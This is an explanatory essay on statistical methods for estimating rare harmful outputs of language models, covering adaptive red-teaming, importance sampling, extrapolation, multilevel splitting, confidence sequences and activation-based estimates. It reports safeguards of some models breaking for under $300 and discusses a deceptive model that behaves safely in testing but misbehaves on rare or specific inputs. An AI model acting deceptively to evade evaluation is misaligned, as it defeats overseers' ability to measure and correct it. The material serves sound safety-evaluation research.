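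A red team has good reason not to rely on optimisation alone, because it can miss common failures. Suppose a team spends all 10,000 attempts improving one kind of attack, while the model fails on one ordinary query in 1,000. The team may never see that failure, but 10,000 ordinary queries would have a 99.995% chance of revealing it. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing the two approaches against each other, since each relies on different assumptions about what the test will miss.

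For deliberate misuse, the cost of an attack may be more informative than its frequency in ordinary use. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The $300 figure is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack against each of the first two models, since someone may find a cheaper one. The failed attacks on the other two don't set a minimum cost for an attacker who tries something else.

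## Can adaptive testing still give a valid estimate?

An adaptive red team gets misleading failure rates because it makes some kinds of attempt more often than users would. If the team records how much more often, an evaluator can correct for it. In the earlier example, attack strategies succeed in either 1% or 50% of attempts. Suppose the team learns to pick a 50% strategy nine times out of ten, while users would pick the two kinds equally often. The team then succeeds in 45.1% of its attempts. To get the rate for users, the evaluator multiplies each result by the users' probability of picking that kind of strategy and divides by the team's. A success with a 50% strategy counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a success with a 1% strategy counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 5, or 25.5%, which is the success rate users would have.

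After each attempt, the team can change its probabilities of picking each strategy. Whatever it has learned so far, the next weighted result has the right expected value, so the average over a fixed number of attempts does too. This works only if the team always has some chance of picking every strategy that users pick, and knows that chance. Human testers can rarely say how likely they were to type a particular prompt. Researchers can calculate the probability of any text a language model writes by multiplying its token probabilities, so they mostly apply the correction to model-generated text.

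### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a fixed prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under a *proposal*, some other model that gives harmful answers more often. Then

P(harm) = sum over x of p(x) h(x)

= sum over x of q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

≈ average of [p(x)/q(x)] h(x) over answers drawn from q.

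The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's *weight*. The method, called *importance sampling*, is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

Suppose a model answers some prompt harmfully once in a million times, and a proposal does so 10% of the time, with every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely as before. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/100,000. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 100/(1,000 × 100,000), or one in a million. Its standard error is about 9.5% of its value. Reaching the same precision by sampling from the original model would take about 110 million answers.

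### When the weights are heavy-tailed

The saving is that large only because the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that harmful answers come in two forms, each with a probability of one in two million. The proposal produces the first form 10% of the time and the second only once in 100 million answers, so each answer of the second form has a weight of 50. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 99.999% chance of missing the second form. The estimate is then about half the true probability, with an apparent standard error of 9.5%. In the remaining 0.001% of samples, the estimate is about 5%, or 50,000 times too high. The method is still unbiased, because its estimates average to the true probability over all possible samples, but almost every evaluator who uses it will get an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

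Weights can even have a Pareto tail. Suppose answers vary along some scale x, on which the tested model's density is e^(-x) and the proposal's is 3e^(-3x). The weight is then e^(2x)/3, and it exceeds t with probability (3t)^(-1.5) for t above 1/3. This is an exact Pareto tail with alpha = 1.5, so the weights have a finite mean but infinite variance. As with reward scores, a limit on length makes the variance finite in principle, but it can still be far larger than the variance estimated from a sample.

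Long answers make this more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches accumulate. For example, if the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights of 400-token answers would be roughly lognormal, and 1,000 such answers would be about as informative as 18 equally weighted ones. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the equivalent number would be less than one.

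This equivalent number is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Yang and colleagues use it to detect unstable weights while they search for a good proposal. A low value clearly signals a problem, but a high value can mislead because the formula includes only the weights in the sample. In the example with two forms of harm, the harmful answers would usually all have the same weight, which would give the effective sample size its maximum value.

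An evaluator can limit the weights by drawing a tenth of the answers from the original model. No weight can then exceed 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many samples as simple counting. However, this doesn't give a tight upper limit on the failure rate. Only about 100 of 1,000 answers would come from the original model, so by the rule of three, a form of harm that only the original model produces could still have a probability of 3%, even if the estimate is one in a million. To claim a much lower limit, the evaluator has to assume that the proposal covers the ways the model fails.

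### Ten to twenty times fewer samples

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability that each of five models would give a harmful answer to each of 313 queries. Their estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with the rates observed in 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it estimated probabilities around 10^(-4) from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

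They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

The accuracy of estimates at a rate of 10^(-4) is hard to confirm because 10,000 ordinary answers would contain only one harmful answer on average. Observing exactly one is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 × 10^(-6) to 5.6 × 10^(-4). Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are unreliable for rare harms. They also left out queries whose reference value was zero. At a true rate of 10^(-4), this would exclude 37% of queries and make the remaining reference values about 1.6 times too high on average. Their results therefore support the claim that estimates at this rate have the right order of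 magnitude, but not that they are much more precise.

A separate check supports the ranking of queries. For 100 of the queries, it compared 100 ordinary answers to the original wording with 100 to the rewrite that had the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites.

The method of Angell and colleagues did less well in an outside test. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied it to three categories of harmful request, with 1,024 samples per run. The reference rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. Simple counting with the same number of samples would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. These harms were common enough that importance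 sampling could offer little advantage over simple counting, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Even so, a proposal distribution that neglects some forms of harm would tend to produce low estimates like the first two.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as 10^(-9), and chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. When the event was the presence of particular tokens, with a probability between 10^(-9) and 10^(-7), their method needed over 800 times less computation than counting on average, including the computation used to build the proposal. For events rarer than 10^(-7), with 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. They report this percentile because the mean squared error can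 depend on huge errors too rare to appear in their repeated runs.

### Extrapolating from a related model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a series of models instead of weights. The series runs from a less safe relative of the tested model, numbered 0, to the tested model itself, numbered 1. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates below 50%, and extend it to 1 to predict the tested model's rate. If the models at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the predicted rate would be one in a million.

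They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. They split these requests into those the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it did not. They then scored each method by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen request from the first group a higher estimate than one from the second. The extrapolation scored as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts.

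That saving applies to ranking requests and doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate to within any stated factor. The ranking is also an imperfect test, because a request with a true compliance rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being placed in the "never complies" group. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe model as the proposal without adjusting it, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned theirs.

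The estimate depends on the line staying straight where nobody has measured it. If the slope doubled above 0.8 in the example, the true rate would be one in 100 million, and testing the models below 0.8 further would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

Their fitting rule can add another error. It stops at the first model with no compliant answers in, say, 100 attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of complying at least once in those attempts, and if it does, its recorded rate is at least 1%. Including such points makes the fitted line too shallow and the forecast too high.

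Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to an entire red-teaming procedure. An evaluator would measure how often a campaign succeeds against less safe models and extrapolate to the one being tested. Campaigns could be fully adaptive, since each would count as one pass/fail trial, but the evaluator would need new evidence that a straight-line extrapolation holds for campaigns.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

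*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a score S has to reach a high level L_K, and L_1, L_2 and so on are lower levels on the way, then

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L_1) × P(S ≥ L_2 | S ≥ L_1) × ... × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K-1)).

The evaluator draws a sample, keeps the results that reach the first level, copies them, and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below that level. The share that reaches the next level estimates the next factor. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, each with a probability of one tenth. With 1,000 independent draws at every stage, or 6,000 in total, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Simple counting would need about 18 million draws to match that. In practice, copies of the same result remain correlated, so the error is larger.

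*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for models whose internals the evaluator can't see. It varies the prompts and raises the severity level in stages, which also produces example prompts and answers at each level. The prompt distribution is part of the definition of the target probability and doesn't depend on the choice of estimator.

Liu and colleagues start with N partial answers of equal weight. At set points, they pause the model, group the answers by how likely each seems to turn out harmful, and continue about the same number from each group. If one of 100 partial answers looks dangerous, they might continue 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and cut the other 99 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0198. The total weight stays at 1, and the estimate is the combined weight of the answers that turn out harmful. They prove that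 this estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* replaces the groups with a learned estimate of each partial answer's chance of reaching the event. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) introduced learned "twist functions" for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. *Foresight* (2026), which applies the technique to physical simulations, shows why a poor estimate needn't cause bias. At each stage, the algorithm multiplies a path's weight by its new estimated chance of reaching the event, divides by the old one, and corrects for any change to how the simulation moves. The first estimate is set to 1, and the last is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the estimates in between cancel.

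Unbiased methods can still be inefficient. Liu and colleagues compared several on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Each of the 40 runs used 14,336 samples. The first row of the table shows the theoretical result for simple counting.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation across runs, per million |
|---|---|---|
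| Simple counting | 12.4 | 29 |
| Liu and colleagues, best grouping shown | 12.9 | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, random grouping | 21.4 | 70 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 16.7 | 37 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43 |

The best grouping was only about twice as efficient as counting, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the error in a single run was typically larger than the probability being estimated. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

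In the test on Llama-3.1-8B, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers in the category with a rate of 0.25%, so all five runs gave an estimate of zero. Splitting has the same weakness as importance sampling. If harmful answers look harmless until the last sentence, the algorithm may discard them before they become recognisable.

Splitting has an advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the two methods with proposals built for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while the splitting variants had errors of 1% to 14%.

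### Stopping early

All these estimates assume that the evaluator doesn't use the results to decide how many samples to take. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same requirement. If an evaluator calculates the interval at ten equally spaced points during a test, at least one of the ten intervals will exclude the true rate about 19% of the time.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build it for a failure rate is to keep every rate p for which

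(n + 1) × P(exactly k failures in n trials at rate p) > 0.05,

where k is the number of failures so far. The left-hand side is the inverse of a likelihood ratio, which compares an equal mixture of all possible failure rates with the single rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never changes. A result called Ville's inequality then says that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

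This protection makes the intervals wider. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.12%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. After 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the interval is a little over twice as wide as the ordinary one. If a tester stops at the first failure, on the tenth attempt, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 55%, so the apparent rate of 10% is a very rough estimate.

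The formula allows for early stopping, but it requires every trial to have the same probability of failure, whatever happened in earlier trials, so it doesn't cover a team that switches strategies or a developer who patches the model during testing. Weighting the results can correct for the switching, and confidence sequences exist for weighted results too, but a useful upper limit again requires a cap on the weights.

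Sometimes an evaluator only needs to choose the safest of several models. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, prove that when the severity threshold is high enough, the model with the lightest tail is also the least likely to exceed it. Their sampling rule, roughly the reverse of an extreme bandit, adapts the number of samples per model so that the chance of a wrong choice falls as fast as possible under their selection method. The rule assumes only Pareto-type tails, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the harm from any of the models.

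### Estimates from a model's internals

The methods described so far require finding failures, in the tested model or a related one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, would do this by modelling the distribution of the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally.

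Suppose an automated detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is 10^(-40), which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, the probability is 1%. Estimating it therefore requires knowing how the features are related.

In its simplest version, the proposal approximates the activations in each layer by a normal distribution and uses that to calculate the distribution in the next layer. The center describes a basic flaw in working layer by layer. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes/no function of the input, and a later layer calculates it again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but an approximation that doesn't account for the shared calculation treats them as independent coin flips and puts the probability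 of agreement at 50%. In its experiments up to then, the center had not beaten importance sampling.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating the probability that a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token. They used small models and randomly generated inputs. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describes one of the methods, which splits each sample's internal vector into a part along an important direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. Ten thousand samples give 100 million artificial ones this way, but the calculation assumes that the two pieces are independent. According to Pernice and Aranguri, importance sampling performed best in this study.

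*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later combined internal activations with multilevel splitting to estimate probabilities between 10^(-9) and 10^(-5). When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, this method beat the recombination method in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Splitting draws from a distribution fitted to the activations, so its estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is right. The tests used tiny models and single tokens, which is far from estimating whether a large model would take a catastrophic action.

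The center argues that even rough estimates could be valuable. A model that only pretends to be safe might make a mistake on one in a trillion test inputs, too rarely for a red team to see but far more often than a safe model would. This argument requires a detector with some chance of recognising the harmful action.

### Other inputs and larger harms

All these estimates refer to a stated distribution. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query can raise its estimated risk by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't apply to an attacker who finds another. An evaluator who knows how attackers choose their wording can reweight the results accordingly, but the samples don't contain that information.

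The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team itself as the input distribution and estimating its chance of finding a failure, even if it usually finds none. This would extract more information from a campaign that found no failures, but the estimate would apply only to that red team. The center gives the example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only on one particular input, which the testers don't know about or can't construct.

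Importance sampling can estimate how often harm exceeds a stated level by setting h(x) to 1 for answers above that level and 0 for all others. But a disaster that the proposal also produces very rarely would be missing from the sample, so the earlier argument against any upper limit on severity applies too.
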